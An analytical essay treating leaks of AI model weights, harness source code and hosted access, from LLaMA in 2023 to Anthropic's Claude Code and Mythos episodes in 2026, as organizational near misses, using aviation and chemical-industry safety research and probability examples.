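# Accidental and unauthorized releases of AI models and code as organizational near misses

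## What AI developers release and to whom

Companies that train large AI models decide how much of each model to release and to whom. Some publish everything a stranger needs to run the model, others keep it on their own servers and sell access, and many do both with different models. Since 2023, several have also had releases they did not intend. A customer's employee posted a model online, testers shared their access with the public, and staff uploaded files they had meant to keep private. Some of these episodes count as near misses, events in which safeguards failed and serious harm was possible but did not follow. The severity of the potential harm depends first of all on what was released.

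### Weights, code and access

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, computers process an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjust the weights until calculations using all of them turn a prompt into a sensible continuation. The weights contain nearly everything that training produces.

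Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor or restrict its use. They can also change the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on examples they choose. After the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA became public, Guzman (2023), in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate*, wrote that anyone could now download the model, tamper with it and deploy it as they liked. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, however, said that fine-tuning LLaMA for harmful tasks would take a fair amount of skill, while spam and disinformation would be easy to produce. Hobbyists do manage to fine-tune leaked models. For example, a page on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, offers a reworked version of a leaked model from the French company Mistral and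 lists a benchmark score for it.

Running a model's weights requires inference code, the program that loads them into memory, feeds in a prompt and computes an answer. This code is tiny compared with the weights, and free versions exist for common model designs, so a developer whose weights leak can't count on a lack of inference code to stop others from running the model. A leak of the inference code alone is less serious, because people who obtain it can see how the model works but can't run it without the weights.

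A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and limits. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, the model proposes an edit or a command, and the harness carries it out, returns the result and enforces the rules about what the model may touch. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) explained that at least some of the product's ability comes from the harness and not from the underlying model. A competitor who reads the harness's source code can copy its design, and someone looking for a way past the safeguards can study how they work, but neither gets the model. Developers disagree about how secret a harness should be. OpenAI deliberately publishes parts of its own, and eWeek's *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents* interpreted this as a bet that the advantage lies in the model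 and its distribution. Anthropic kept its harness closed, as though the advantage lay partly there.

Most people who use AI have none of these things, only hosted access. Their computer sends a prompt over the internet to a server belonging to the developer or a partner. The server runs the model and returns only the answer. Other programs can make the same kind of request through an API (application programming interface). Either way, the user presents a credential, such as a password or a secret key, which the server checks. The holder of a credential can ask the model for whatever the developer's filters allow and keep the answers, but never receives the weights. The researcher Toby Shevlane uses the term *structured access* for offering a model's abilities only through such a controlled channel. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes its appeal to developers,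 who can enforce rules on use, monitor what users do, and revoke access.

### From internal use to open weights

A release is any act that gives people outside the developer access to weights or code, or lets them use a model. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes six levels of access to a model: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. More closed access concentrates power in the companies that own the models, while more open access leaves developers fewer ways to limit the risks. Solaiman found that large companies tended to keep their powerful systems closed, while organizations founded on openness tended to publish theirs. Four positions along this range are enough to follow the leaks.

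In the most restricted case, only the developer's own staff can use the model, and outsiders may not know that it exists. Developers often widen access first by hosting the model for selected testers. OpenAI gave artists this kind of early access to Sora, its video generator. Anthropic gave it to selected companies for Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding security flaws. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic chose 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. When the testers are firms of that size, a great many people can still have access.

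With gated weights, the developer gives the model files only to people it approves, usually under terms that forbid passing them on. Meta released LLaMA this way in February 2023, approving researchers case by case. Gated access to a hosted model also begins with an application and approval, but testers must go through the developer's server for every answer. Researchers who have the weights can run the model without contacting the developer again, so the main safeguard against further distribution is their promise not to share the files.

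Anyone can download open weights without the developer's approval. In December 2023 Mistral posted a bare link to an 87-gigabyte download containing its model Mixtral 8x7B, and published a full description three days later, as the programmer Simon Willison recounted. The link was to a torrent, a way of sharing files in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. Mistral wanted its model to spread this way, but leakers have also used torrents to share files without the developers' consent.

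The term "open" covers different degrees of release. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, distinguishes fully open models, whose developers publish the weights, source code, training data and all other components, from models that anyone may download but whose developers withhold some components. For the most capable models, it recommends against unrestricted release and proposes staged release and gated access. This approach depends on effective access restrictions, and when developers share weights, every approved recipient must keep them from leaking.

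### Why a copy is hard to take back

The largest version of LLaMA has 65 billion parameters. A common format stores each one in 16 bits, which is two bytes, so the whole model comes to

65,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 130,000,000,000 bytes, or about 130 gigabytes.

A one-terabyte drive can hold seven copies of the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and a 100-megabit-per-second home connection can download one in about three hours. The smallest LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. People can shrink these files further by quantisation, which VentureBeat described as replacing long numeric sequences in the model with shorter ones. At four bits per parameter, the 65-billion-parameter model shrinks to roughly 33 gigabytes, with some loss of quality. Running a model of this size requires far more expensive hardware than storing it, which is an obstacle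 for casual downloaders, but anyone can rent the hardware by the hour.

Deleting a model's published weights does not remove the copies other people have made, which work as well as the original. Microsoft researchers published the weights of a model, WizardLM-2, in April 2024 and deleted them a few hours later. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it elsewhere. One copy, Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B* (2024), comes with instructions for running it. Source code can be copied in the same way, and its files are even smaller. When the code of Claude Code leaked in March 2026, developers copied it across the code-sharing site GitHub within hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026).

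Hosted access ends when the developer revokes the credential or turns off the server. In June 2026 Anthropic cut off all customers from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to comply with a US government order that cited national security (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). A developer can also cut off individual customers. The security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco kept access to the earlier Mythos preview, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. If those customers had held the weights on their own drives, Anthropic could only have asked them to stop using the models.

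This is why Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, judged the leak of access to Sora much less damaging than a leak of its code and weights would have been. But revoking access cannot take back answers the model has already given, which matters when an answer might describe an unpatched flaw in somebody's software. The developer also has to notice the unauthorized access before revoking it. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the outsiders who got into Claude Mythos Preview first did so on the day Anthropic announced it, and still had access when Bloomberg broke the story later that month.

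### Accidents, violations and their causes

A release is accidental if nobody at the developer intended it, or if it went out before a required step was done, such as when staff publish a model they meant to release but forget to test it first. A release is unauthorized if somebody makes it knowingly and without the right to do so. A single leak can involve both if an employee exposes a file by accident and an outsider spreads it, knowing they shouldn't.

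The psychologist James Reason, who studied accidents in aviation, medicine and nuclear power, made finer distinctions. In a passage that the Flight Safety Foundation reproduces, he separates slips and lapses, in which the plan is sound but the action goes wrong, from mistakes, in which people follow the plan exactly but the plan is wrong. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, whether or not the person means any harm. An engineer who uploads the wrong file has made a slip, one who follows a release checklist that lacks a safety test has made a mistake, and a tester who posts a credential in protest has committed a violation. A warning before upload may catch the slip, but it will not stop the protester, who already knows what the upload does.

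*Human error* (Reason, 2000) attributes the damage one person's error can do to latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers, managers and writers of procedures build into a system, often years before anything goes wrong. An example is the storage system at Anthropic described in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026), which made every uploaded file public unless someone changed the setting. Nobody can predict who will forget to change such a setting or when, but anyone who looks can find it beforehand and fix it.

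Software companies look for such weaknesses after a failure by writing a postmortem. Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines it as a written record of an incident, its impact, the response, the root causes and the follow-up (or corrective) actions to prevent a repeat. A postmortem is blameless when it looks for causes without accusing any person or team. Engineers who expect punishment leave out the details that would explain the failure, which, Kitchen Soap's *Learning from Failure at Etsy* argues, makes a repeat all but certain. Google's version assumes that everyone involved had good intentions, which suits an accidental release better than an unauthorized one. Even after a deliberate leak, though, a developer can ask without blaming anybody why a single recipient was able to defeat the limits on access.

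### The episodes, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Episode | What got out | Who let it out | Could the developer recall it? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | LLaMA (Meta) | Gated weights | An unidentified person, through a link on the forum 4chan | No. Torrents spread the files | CyberScoop |
| January 2024 | Miqu (Mistral) | Quantised weights of an older model | An employee of an early-access customer | No. Outsiders went on to fine-tune it | VentureBeat; Hugging Face |
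| April 2024 | WizardLM-2 (Microsoft) | Weights, before a required toxicity test | The company's own researchers | No. Microsoft deleted them within hours, after others had made copies | 404 Media |
| November 2024 | Sora (OpenAI) | Hosted access to an unreleased video model | Artists testing it, in protest | Yes. OpenAI shut off access the same day | Goldman |
| February 2025 | Claude Code (Anthropic) | Source code of an early version of the harness | Anthropic, by accident | Only at the source. Anthropic took the code down, which does not reach copies | Nolan |
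| March 2026 | Draft files (Anthropic) | Close to 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft post about the Mythos model | Anthropic, through an error in configuring its web publishing system | In part. Anthropic closed the store, but Fortune already had the draft | Nolan |
| March 2026 | Claude Code (Anthropic) | About 500,000 lines of the harness's source code | Anthropic, through a packaging error | No. Copies were on GitHub within hours | Axios |
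| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Hosted access to a restricted model | Members of a private online group, one of them a contractor for Anthropic | Yes in principle. The group still had access when the press first reported it | Quiroz-Gutierrez |

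## When a leak counts as a near miss

In a near miss, one or more safeguards fail and serious harm is possible but does not occur. These safeguards, which safety engineers call barriers, can be technical, like a login page, or procedural, like a rule that a second engineer must approve every upload. Aviation and the chemical industry have worked with near misses for decades, so their definitions are a sensible place to start.

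### Definitions from aviation, chemical plants and the OECD

The strictest definition covers aircraft that almost collide. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents* defines a near midair collision as an encounter in which two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other and might have collided, or in which a pilot or crew member reports a collision hazard. Investigators look into every report. The 500-foot threshold is useful because people can agree on the distance even when they disagree about how dangerous the encounter was.

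Most near misses are harder to measure. In 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. The United pilots told their company, but there was no mechanism for sharing the warning with other airlines (NASA, 2021). In April 1976 NASA and the FAA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to collect such warnings from the whole industry.

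ASRS lets the person reporting judge what is worth reporting. The FAA invites pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and others to submit a report whenever they believe aviation safety was compromised. Reports may describe hazardous situations as well as unsafe occurrences, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. A regulation quoted in NASA (2016) bars the FAA from using the reports to punish anyone, except for information about accidents and criminal offenses, which the program excludes altogether. A similar scheme for AI companies would suit accidental uploads by engineers better than theft by insiders.

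Chemical plants define near misses more loosely. Bridges (2000), in *Get Near Misses Reported*, describes a near miss as a potentially damaging sequence of events and conditions that did no harm, and warns that the definition can be vague and differs from site to site. Bridges also explains that only about one accident occurs for every 10,000 errors and failures, so a plant that investigates only accidents will miss nearly everything that goes wrong. *Near-miss incident management in the chemical process industry* (Phimister et al., 2003) draws on more than 100 interviews at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical facilities to develop a seven-stage framework that a site can use to find weaknesses in its near-miss program.

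For AI, the closest thing to an official vocabulary comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm can be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is defined the same way, except that it "could plausibly lead" to harm. Near misses count as hazards. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) kept both definitions.

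The OECD's experts first gave near misses a separate tier between hazards and incidents. They dropped it because they saw no objective way to tell when a hazard had come close to causing an incident. That difficulty is real, but merging near misses with hazards obscures a useful difference. A hazard can go unnoticed for years, while a near miss happens on a particular day and leaves a trail that investigators can follow. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats how far a risk has materialized as one of seven choices that designers of any reporting system must make, and near misses are the difficult middle of that scale.

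Whoever calls a leak a near miss should be able to name the barrier that failed and describe a small, realistic change that would have led to serious harm. This test is a workable substitute for a fixed threshold like the 500 feet used to define near misses between aircraft. If a self-driving car runs a red light at an empty crossing, the change is the presence of a pedestrian. If an employee puts a file in a public folder, the change may be a more sensitive file that the same employee handles. If a tester shares a password, it may be a more dangerous person using it. If nobody can describe such a change, the leak was embarrassing but not a near miss.

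### Accidents, hazards and security breaches

A storage system like Anthropic's, which made files public by default, can illustrate a hazard, a near miss and an accident. On the day a company installs it, the system is a hazard, because nothing has happened yet but harm could plausibly follow. If an employee forgets the setting and exposes a document that would help criminals attack a hospital, but the company removes it before anyone finds it, the company has had a near miss. If criminals find the document and use it, the result is an accident. Aviation also separates incidents from accidents by what followed. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, counts as incidents only "occurrences, other than accidents" that affected or could have affected safety, as quoted by Georgetown University.

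A security breach is any unauthorized access, whatever the outcome, so not every breach is a near miss. A breach that exposes only harmless information isn't one, and a breach that shuts down a power grid is an accident. A near miss can also happen without a breach. Microsoft's researchers published WizardLM-2 before it had undergone a toxicity test that was required as a safeguard, but they revealed no secret because the company had meant to publish the model anyway.

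### The argument that harmless leaks are warnings

Safety engineers care about near misses because of what might happen next time. Applied to AI releases, their reasoning goes like this:

1. A barrier failed.
2. The same barrier guards something dangerous, or will do so in the future.
3. Luck or low stakes averted harm, and no further barrier did.
4. The leak is therefore evidence about future harm.

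Once a file has leaked, it is usually easy to show that a barrier failed but harder to identify which one. For LLaMA, it was mainly the approved researchers' promise not to share the weights. Anthropic's public-by-default storage had hardly any barrier, only a setting that staff had to remember to change. In cases like these, the leak reveals poor design more than a breakdown, and the company needs a new barrier because repairing the old one would achieve little.

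The most doubtful step in treating a leak as a near miss is assuming that the barrier that failed also guards something dangerous. In a chemical plant, a valve that drips one day holds back the same chemical the next. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers can therefore tell plant workers that near misses indicate problems in one or more safety systems, and that a more serious incident may follow if nobody corrects them. An AI developer can object that its blogging software never handles model weights, which are stored on other machines under other controls, so an exposed draft is evidence only about the blog.

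The objection is right about the software, but barriers also depend on people. The same company may have the same deadlines, careless habits with permissions and reluctance to delay a launch across both systems. Outsiders can rarely check whether it does, so inferences from one system to the other should rest only on what the two demonstrably share. Anthropic leaked source code of Claude Code in February 2025 and again in March 2026. Those leaks are good evidence about the company's next software package but weak evidence about the security of its weights.

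Low stakes are a poor reason to leave a barrier unrepaired if the developer expects to put more capable models behind it. According to CyberScoop, the easy misuses of the leaked LLaMA were spam and disinformation. If a developer kept the same approval process for a later model that finds security flaws as well as Claude Mythos Preview does, a leak could do far more harm, even though the process would be no weaker than before.

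The third premise concerns why harm did not follow. An early OECD working definition counted an event as a near miss only if circumstance, rather than a safety measure, had prevented the harm. The definition at the start of this section is broader, because an event can qualify even if a later barrier caught it. When artists shared their access to Sora, OpenAI shut it off the same day, which is partly reassuring because one barrier worked after another had failed. Deleting WizardLM-2, however, did nothing about the copies already made, so if those copies were harmless, it was because of the model's limited capabilities.

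A report that no harm followed a leak can also mean that nobody noticed any. A developer can't monitor people who run leaked weights on their own machines, and a fraud victim is unlikely to learn which model wrote the message. The near-miss label is therefore provisional, especially for leaked weights, and might have to change years later.

A leak of source code can be an accident for the developer's finances and a near miss for everyone else, so anyone classifying a leak should say which harm they mean. The developer loses its secrets at once, and the OECD's definitions give some support for calling that an accident. Perset and Aranda count violations of intellectual property rights as harm, and place financial and reputational damage to organizations under harm to property. Similarly, if a tank of solvent drains away without catching fire, the plant has lost its solvent and narrowly avoided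 an explosion. A company should not use the term "near miss" to make a real loss sound smaller.

The opposite objection is that some leaks did good. Outsiders fine-tuned Mistral's leaked model, and people who want AI to be open may think nobody should have prevented that leak. They may well be right about that model. But a leak is evidence only about whether a developer can keep a model private, which is a separate question from whether it should publish one. Someone who welcomes the leak of a harmless model still has reason to worry if the same weakness could release a dangerous one. If the developer will never have anything dangerous to protect, the second premise fails and the objection succeeds.

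### A worked example

How much should a harmless leak worry anyone? Some invented figures give a sense of it. Suppose a developer makes 500 releases a year, counting every software package, web page and model. One release in 100 slips past the checks, and one slip in 50 carries something dangerous. The chance that any given release is a dangerous slip is

1/100 × 1/50 = 1/5,000.

If the releases are independent of one another, the chance of at least one dangerous slip in a year is

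1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^500 ≈ 0.095, or about 9.5%.

This developer would have about five slips a year and, on average, one dangerous slip every ten years. Each slip has a 98% chance of being harmless, so five in a row will all be harmless about 90% of the time (0.98^5 ≈ 0.90). Five harmless leaks are therefore almost no evidence that leaks are harmless, because this developer would have the same record in most years.

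The result depends heavily on the second and third premises. If one slip in 10 were dangerous instead of one in 50, perhaps because the company's models had become more capable, the yearly chance would rise to about 39%. If the company added an independent barrier that caught nine in 10 dangerous slips, the chance would drop from 9.5% to about 1%. If dangerous material never went through this process, the chance would be zero, regardless of how many blog drafts leaked.

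An outsider doesn't know the slip rate and has to infer it from leaks. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the outsider starts out thinking rates of one in 100 and one in 1,000 are equally likely, then sees every slip for a year.

| What the outsider knows | Probability that the slip rate is 1 in 100 | Chance of a dangerous slip in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 5.3% |
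| There was at least one slip | 72% | 7.1% |
| There were at least two slips | 91% | 8.8% |

A single leak is modest evidence, because even a careful developer would have about a 39% chance of at least one slip in 500 releases. Repeated leaks are much harder to attribute to chance. AIChE similarly says that chemical plants must report, collect and analyze near misses, even those that may not need their own investigation, because a serious trend may show up only across many of them. Only the AI company itself can do this calculation properly, since outsiders see only the leaks that become public.

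### How people judge near misses

A series of experiments suggests that people often react to near misses in the opposite way to what the arithmetic implies. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure, depending on the version of the story. Participants gave similar ratings after a success and a near miss, but significantly different ones after a failure.

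A second set of studies tested how people acted after learning about near misses. In the computer-based version, students entered the daily operations of a simulated vehicle, could look up estimates of wheel damage, and earned money based on the result. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same failure data, but only one group read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option.

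Dillon and Tinsley concluded that participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. They had considered and rejected a more innocent explanation, that a rational person might lower their estimate a little because surviving a danger is some evidence that it was smaller than it seemed. Their finding would be troubling for a company that relies on written risk assessments, because the people making the decisions could become bolder while the written estimate stayed the same.

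The first experiment is an example of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the person knew when making it. Pilots show it too. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* describes a study in which 142 pilots read fictional stories about colleagues who took off into doubtful weather without being qualified to fly on instruments. The pilots treated close calls much like flights that had ended safely. In a later study, participants considered four scenarios, including a flight with minimum fuel and a landing in freezing rain, each with a good or a bad ending. According to PsyPost's *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias*, the ending affected how they rated the decision's quality, the risk, and their own likelihood of doing the same. Flying expertise evidently did not protect them from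 the bias, and there is little reason to think an AI company's staff would be protected by knowing machine learning.

Dillon and Tinsley suggest that organizations lose a chance to learn when they fail to hold managers accountable for near misses. This is in tension with the blameless postmortem, but a company can do both if it examines a decision that avoided harm by luck as thoroughly as one that caused harm, and doesn't punish honest errors.

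### Resilient and vulnerable readings

A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) distinguishes a resilient interpretation, in which a disaster did not occur and the system looks robust, from a vulnerable one, in which a disaster almost happened. People who took the resilient view underestimated later dangers and made riskier decisions, such as doing nothing to reduce a hazard. The vulnerable view encouraged them to take precautions. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, among people with varying levels of expertise.

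Both readings can fit the same facts. After the leak of Claude Code's source in March 2026, one manager could correctly point out that the leaked files contained no model weights, and conclude that the important things were safe. Another could point out that one packaging error had published about 500,000 lines of code, ask what else the packaging step would have let through, and so identify something to repair.

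People seem more likely to read a near miss as a sign of vulnerability when the damage is visible. In the first of two experiments in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), Dillon and Tinsley told participants about a hurricane threat and varied what they knew about earlier storms. Those who learned of a near miss with no bad consequences were less likely to protect themselves than those who had no information or who learned of one with striking negative details. The information made people more optimistic, which helped to explain their choices, but it did not change their general appetite for risk.

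Another possible mechanism is base-rate neglect, the tendency to focus on the details of one case and forget how often such cases go wrong. *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) links risky decisions after near misses to this tendency. In the worked example, someone would remember that last month's leak was only a blog draft but forget that one slip in 50 is dangerous. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for workplace safety specialists, says that most people take near misses for false alarms until something bad happens, and that safety professionals are nearly the only ones who see them as warnings beforehand.

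These experiments mostly measure what individuals choose in imagined situations, and effects in real life may be smaller. PreventionWeb describes a study of people in South Carolina who had evacuated unnecessarily for Hurricane Bertha. That experience played only a minor role in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached. An unneeded evacuation is a false alarm and not quite a near miss, but the result suggests that a single experience may not change behavior much. Companies also have procedures, records and specialist staff that might correct individuals' mistakes.

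### What airlines learned from near misses

Airlines are a good place to test whether organizations learn from near misses, since they record both accidents and lesser incidents. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University, with Dillon and Tinsley, studied US airline data from 1990 to 2007 in a paper published in 2016. Airlines had fewer accidents after an earlier accident, whether their own or another airline's, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses without clear signs of serious danger.

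The same contrast appears in the hurricane experiment, but here it concerns whole companies with strong reasons to be careful. According to Georgetown University's account of the paper, success is part of the problem because it leads decision makers to turn established practices into routines and search less for improvements. Tinsley has since argued that poor leadership is sometimes to blame when organizations fail to learn from near misses, but that more basic psychological factors also play a part.

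The airline result suggests that AI developers may not learn from harmless leaks as a matter of course. An exposed draft or batch of source code resembles the incidents airlines ignored much more than those they learned from. AI developers also have far less data. Airlines could compare their accident rates over many years, but no comparable count exists of serious harm from leaked models, so a developer that became more careless might see no change in its results for a long time.

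Madsen and colleagues suggested that airlines widen the range of near misses that staff report, according to Newswise. They also suggested that airlines stay alert to departures from normal practice and find their root causes, starting with events that the industry once considered unacceptable but now accepts as normal because they happen so often. For an AI developer, a second leak of the same product's source code would be an obvious place to start.

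## Weights passed on by approved recipients: LLaMA and Miqu

A company that gives outsiders a copy of a model's weights depends on every one of them to keep it private. LLaMA's weights leaked in March 2023, apparently through someone Meta had approved to receive them. In January 2024, an employee of a Mistral customer leaked an older Mistral model, which became known as Miqu. Both companies had shared the files on purpose and could not get them back after the leaks. Nobody seems to have broken into either company's systems.

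### How Meta shared LLaMA

Meta had tried a more open release a few months earlier, in November 2022, when it published Galactica, a language model trained on scientific texts, with a public demonstration. Scientists complained that the model cited papers that did not exist and wrote about the benefits of eating crushed glass, and Meta shut the demonstration down after three days. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) traces the caution of the LLaMA release to this episode. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, explained the restrictions by recalling the abuse Meta had received the last time it gave everyone a language model.

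Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Meta argued in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that few researchers could afford to train or run large language models, and that without full access they could not properly study why these models produce bias, toxic comments and false statements. To prevent misuse, it limited the license to noncommercial research and would consider applications case by case from academics, people in government and civil society, and industry laboratories.

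To get the weights, an applicant filled in a Google form, according to the instructions in *LLaMA*, Meta's public code repository for the model. If Meta approved the request, it emailed a signed link, which is a web address containing a code that the server accepts as proof of permission. The applicant pasted the link into a short script, which downloaded the files from Meta's servers. Meta could use the form to turn away people with no research purpose, but otherwise it relied on the researchers' promises.

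### The torrent and the download link

The weights were public within about a week. CyberScoop and The Verge both date the leak to Friday, March 3, when someone posted a link to a torrent of LLaMA on 4chan. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts the post a day earlier and names the poster as "llamanon". Someone then opened a pull request (a proposed change that a code repository's owners can accept or reject) asking Meta to add the torrent to LLaMA's own page. The pull request's title suggested that this would save bandwidth, and the proposed change placed the torrent next to Meta's application form, which the magazine took as a dig at the whole process.

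The leaker had also mistakenly left their own download link from Meta in the torrent. In an interview transcript that he published under the name shawwn, the independent AI researcher Shawn Presser describes finding the link among the files he had already received, while the rest of the torrent was set to take more than 16 hours. The link still worked, and Presser used it to download the models from Meta at 220 megabytes per second, fast enough to fetch the largest one, at 130 gigabytes, in about ten minutes. He then told everyone else about the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. About 90 minutes later, Presser had put a full copy on a commercial storage service that charges nothing for outgoing data, and had set up a script to download the models from there.

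Anyone who found the link could use it unless Meta had disabled it, so it was more useful for identifying a leaker than for preventing a leak. Presser assumed that Meta had generated a separate link for each applicant and could look up the one in the torrent. Analytics India Magazine similarly wrote that the leaker had included a unique identifier meant for tracking leakers. Matching the link to an applicant would not have proved that the applicant was the leaker, because people forward emails and lose control of accounts.

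The weights themselves probably carried no identifier. In The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*, the machine learning engineer Matthew Di Ferrante said he had compared the leaked model with the version Meta distributed and found that they matched. If Meta had altered each recipient's copy to make it traceable, the two should have differed slightly. So a leaker who left the link out of the torrent might have been untraceable.

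### Meta's response and the senators' questions

In Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a Meta spokesperson conceded that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", but defended the release strategy as balancing responsibility and openness. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about whether the leaked model was authentic and where it came from. It does not appear to have since named a source or disclosed whether it looked up the link.

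Meta used copyright claims to slow the spread. Hugging Face removed copies at Meta's request, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, warned users not to upload the weights. On March 20, a contractor acting for Meta sent GitHub a notice (Meta, 2023) against Presser's repository, which contained a script for downloading LLaMA. GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories, most of them copies that other users had made. It is unsettled whether copyright covers weights, since an automatic calculation produces them. Such notices also work only against companies that host files, not against torrents.

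Three months after the leak, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and the senior minority member of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They accepted that open models help outsiders find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating AI. But they called the spread of LLaMA predictable, and wrote that Meta appeared to have done no meaningful risk assessment before the release. They asked nine questions and wanted answers by June 15. The most relevant to gated access were these:

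- How many researchers had Meta approved, by what criteria, and with what technical and administrative safeguards against their passing the model on?
- What had Meta done since to track where the model went and how people used it, including for fraud against Meta's own users?
- Had Meta changed its policies because of the leak, and what had it learned?
- Had it considered alternatives, such as an API or a restricted environment on its own computers?
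- Did it have rules for deciding when a model was too capable to publish?

The remaining questions concerned safety training, how Meta weighs risks before a release, and whether it trains models on its customers' personal data.

A good postmortem would have answered most of the senators' questions about the leak. Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter, according to VentureBeat, but restated Meta's commitment to open research at a staff meeting the same week. Meta does not appear to have published a reply, though it may have replied privately. Outsiders still don't know how many people held the weights when they leaked.

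The senators' questions about who had the files mattered more than their complaint that LLaMA wrote a note from a fake son asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to write. LLaMA was a raw model, which continues a text and has not had the further training that teaches a chatbot to refuse. Meta could have added that training, but people with the weights could have fine-tuned the refusals away.

### From the leak to Llama 2

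Meta loosened its release policy, although the senators had hinted that it should tighten it. Before the end of June, VentureBeat reported that the company wanted to make its next model available for commercial use. On July 18, six weeks after the letter, Meta released Llama 2 with downloadable weights, free for research and for most businesses. It restricted use only by companies with more than 700 million monthly users, mainly to deter its largest competitors.

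According to LeCun, the leak influenced this decision. He told Goldman that the demand for the leaked model surprised Meta's leaders. Developers and researchers wrote directly to Zuckerberg, LeCun and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, urging them to open the model to everyone. The messages led to weekly calls about what to do with the next version. Opponents of an open release feared that customers who got used to a free product would never pay for it, and they worried about the legal consequences if somebody used the model for hacking. Zuckerberg listened to all sides and decided in favor of an open release. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the failed attempt to keep LLaMA private had felt "a bit like Swiss cheese".

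The leak can't fully explain why Meta released Llama 2 widely. LeCun had wanted open research since Zuckerberg recruited him in 2013, and Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research lab, also favored a wide release. Meta was behind its competitors and hoped that outside developers would help it catch up. It had restricted LLaMA largely because of the reaction to Galactica, so Llama 2 was partly a return to its earlier practice. According to The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI*, Zuckerberg also defended open release on safety grounds in 2023, pointing to the systems' still limited capabilities, and accepted that Meta would have to reconsider if AI became superintelligent.

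Opening the next model is an unusual corrective action. It prevents another leak of the same kind, because the weights are already public, but it doesn't make the company any better at keeping a model private. Meta did have tighter download links by the time of Llama 2, though they had little left to protect because that model was public. Its Llama 2 instructions warned users that their links would expire after 24 hours and a certain number of downloads. If the first LLaMA links had any such limit, it was loose enough for Presser to use someone else's link.

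### Meta's release policy in 2026

Meta now publishes the weights of some models and withholds those of its best one. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer, and announced that it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market (Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*). Zuckerberg published an essay the same day, warning that if a few people, companies or governments controlled superintelligence, everyone else would be worse off (Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). This goes further than his position in 2023, which was that he would reconsider openness once AI reached superintelligence.

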